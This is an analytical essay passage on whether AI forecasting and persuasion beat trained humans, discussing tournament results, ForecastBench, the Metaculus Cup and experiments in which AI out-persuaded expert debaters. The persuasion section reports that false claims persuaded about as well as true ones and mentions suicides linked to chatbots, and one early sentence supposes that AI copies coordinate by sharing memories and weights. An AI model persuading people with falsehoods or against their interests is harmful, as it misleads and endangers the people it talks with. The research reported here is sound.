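If power belongs to groups, as Patel argues, AI systems have an advantage that has little to do with how clever any one of them is. In a reply to Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader notes that people can run as many copies of a model as they have computing power for. Smith makes the same point about the economy, where birth rates limit the number of human minds but a company can add artificial ones by building more data centres. Another of Patel's readers expects AI systems to cooperate with each other more easily than with people, since they can share memories and even the numbers that make up the model.

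A thousand copies can do a thousand jobs at once, but they may be poor at correcting one another. If each member of a group makes errors of the same typical size, and any two members' errors correlate at *c*, then

variance of the group's average error = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*

where *N* is the size of the group and one member's error has a variance of 1. If the errors of a thousand copies correlate at .8, the variance falls only to .80, and the typical error, which is its square root, shrinks by about 11%. Ten people whose errors correlate at .3 would reduce their typical error by 39%. A group of copies therefore needs variety, perhaps from different models or different information, to gain what a good human team gains.

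Patel's evidence that groups benefit from intelligence comes partly from Garett Jones's comparisons of national IQ averages, which are the weakest part of the argument. Many of those averages come from collections that the psychologist Richard Lynn helped compile. Critics object that the figures for some poor countries rest on small or unrepresentative samples, and that the tests may not measure the same thing in people with little schooling. Schooling also raises test scores, so a country may have high scores partly because it is rich.

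Even with perfect data, a strong correlation between countries' average IQ and average income would not show that smart people make their neighbours richer. Suppose a person's income depends only on their own ability and on luck that varies from person to person. In a country of millions the luck averages out, so average ability and average income would correlate almost perfectly across countries, although nobody benefited from anyone else's ability. If an extra IQ point went with a larger gain in income when comparing countries than when comparing individuals, that would be evidence of a benefit to others. Patel's broader point doesn't depend on the national data, because firms and armies plainly do things that no individual could.

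### A prediction about forecasting

Most of these arguments are hard to test, but Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction that can be checked. A reader of their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, quotes them as predicting that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance affects the outcome so much that nobody can do much better than people already do.

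For some time, the results of forecasting tournaments supported their view. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists how far bots trailed the professional forecasters of Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The gaps were 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points on Metaculus's scoring, and only the 8.9-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professionals were still ahead, but projected that AI systems could surpass its wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027.

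In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the *p*-value was .41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear 41% of the time. This result is compatible with equal ability or a small difference in either direction. The institute also warned that its superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions.

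Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within weeks. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the 2024 forecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its objection matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which mentions teams. In another post, *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, the company says it has invited the leading AI companies to a proper contest and none has accepted.

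Some of the ForecastBench questions also come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market's price. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at .994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any entrant had improved on the price. As of 11 August, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them had done worse than the price. About 26 of the 527 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck, and none had beaten the price by more than chance could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that people are near the limit, but it could also mean that a few hundred questions are too few to show an improvement on the market.

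A more direct contest ended on 5 September 2026, when an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, while humans came third and fourth. Entrants predicted things like the price of oil, restrictions on data centres and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and those whose forecasts stayed closest to the right answer for longest won the most points. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

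This was a defeat for many experienced forecasters, on questions whose answers no one yet knew. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and few of the questions the report mentions were about geopolitics. The scoring also rewards constant updating, which is easier for software than for people with jobs. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen calls such tournament results closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI's main advantage is effort, since a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

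Whether AI will forecast much better than the best people depends on how much of the future is predictable. Scott Alexander discusses this in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Daniel Reeves argues that humans may be near the limit, because a 2010 study he co-authored found that prediction markets for sports and films were only 3% to 6% more accurate than simple statistical models. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly, which makes results unusually hard to predict. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters.

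By his own rough estimates, if a prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that later happens, the best possible AI would give it between 54% and 62% on average. Even a four-point gain may be very profitable for someone who can use it repeatedly. A fund that wins 54% of its even-money bets and stakes 8% of its money each time would have about 25 times its starting money after 540 wins and 460 losses. In practice, its own bets would soon move the prices. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch had earned 6% in a few months on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market.

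Gaining power also depends on predicting what would happen under each policy one might choose, and these contests mostly leave out such conditional questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them about a year earlier, and that experts he spoke to think they are still behind top superforecasters. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are studying the problem with a strategy game, in which they can go back to a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

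The prediction about forecasting is in doubt but has not clearly failed. AI systems now forecast as well as many trained individuals, but no fair contest has compared them with well-organised human teams on geopolitics. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, so readers can compare some of them as events unfold.

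### A prediction about persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor, although it tests a somewhat different claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, then rated it again. The table compares the changes in rating with those after a chat on an unrelated topic.

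| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching. In that time they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1 in comparisons within each experiment, but the debaters' own improvement was too small to rule out chance.

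AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. This is little comfort to anyone worried about AI's power, since nobody outside an experiment has to slow it down. But it is evidence that speed and quantity can produce an advantage without superior insight.

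In the remaining experiment, AI competed with canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

None of this is quite persuasion against self-interest. People usually lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Part of a £1 bonus is a tiny sum to give up, and many people are glad to give to charity. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

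The experiments also had strangers exchange text messages, which may suit AI better than conversation in person or with a trusted friend. The human persuaders worked alone and could not paste in prepared answers, so the experiments didn't test the teams with automated tools that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* cites suicides linked to chatbots as evidence that AI can persuade people to harm themselves. The stakes in those cases were far higher than a £1 bonus, but without a comparison to human persuaders, the cases can't show that AI is more persuasive than a trained person. An experiment that tried to persuade people to seriously harm their own interests would be unethical, so this part of the prediction may be hard to test directly. Researchers could still raise the stakes within reason, for example by letting participants give away a day's pay.

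In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their worldview can seem almost tautological. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are valuable because they could turn out to be false. If human teams with good tools keep pace with AI over the next few years, that would be evidence that people are near the limit on these tasks, whereas a wide and lasting AI lead would show that the limit was further away than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.
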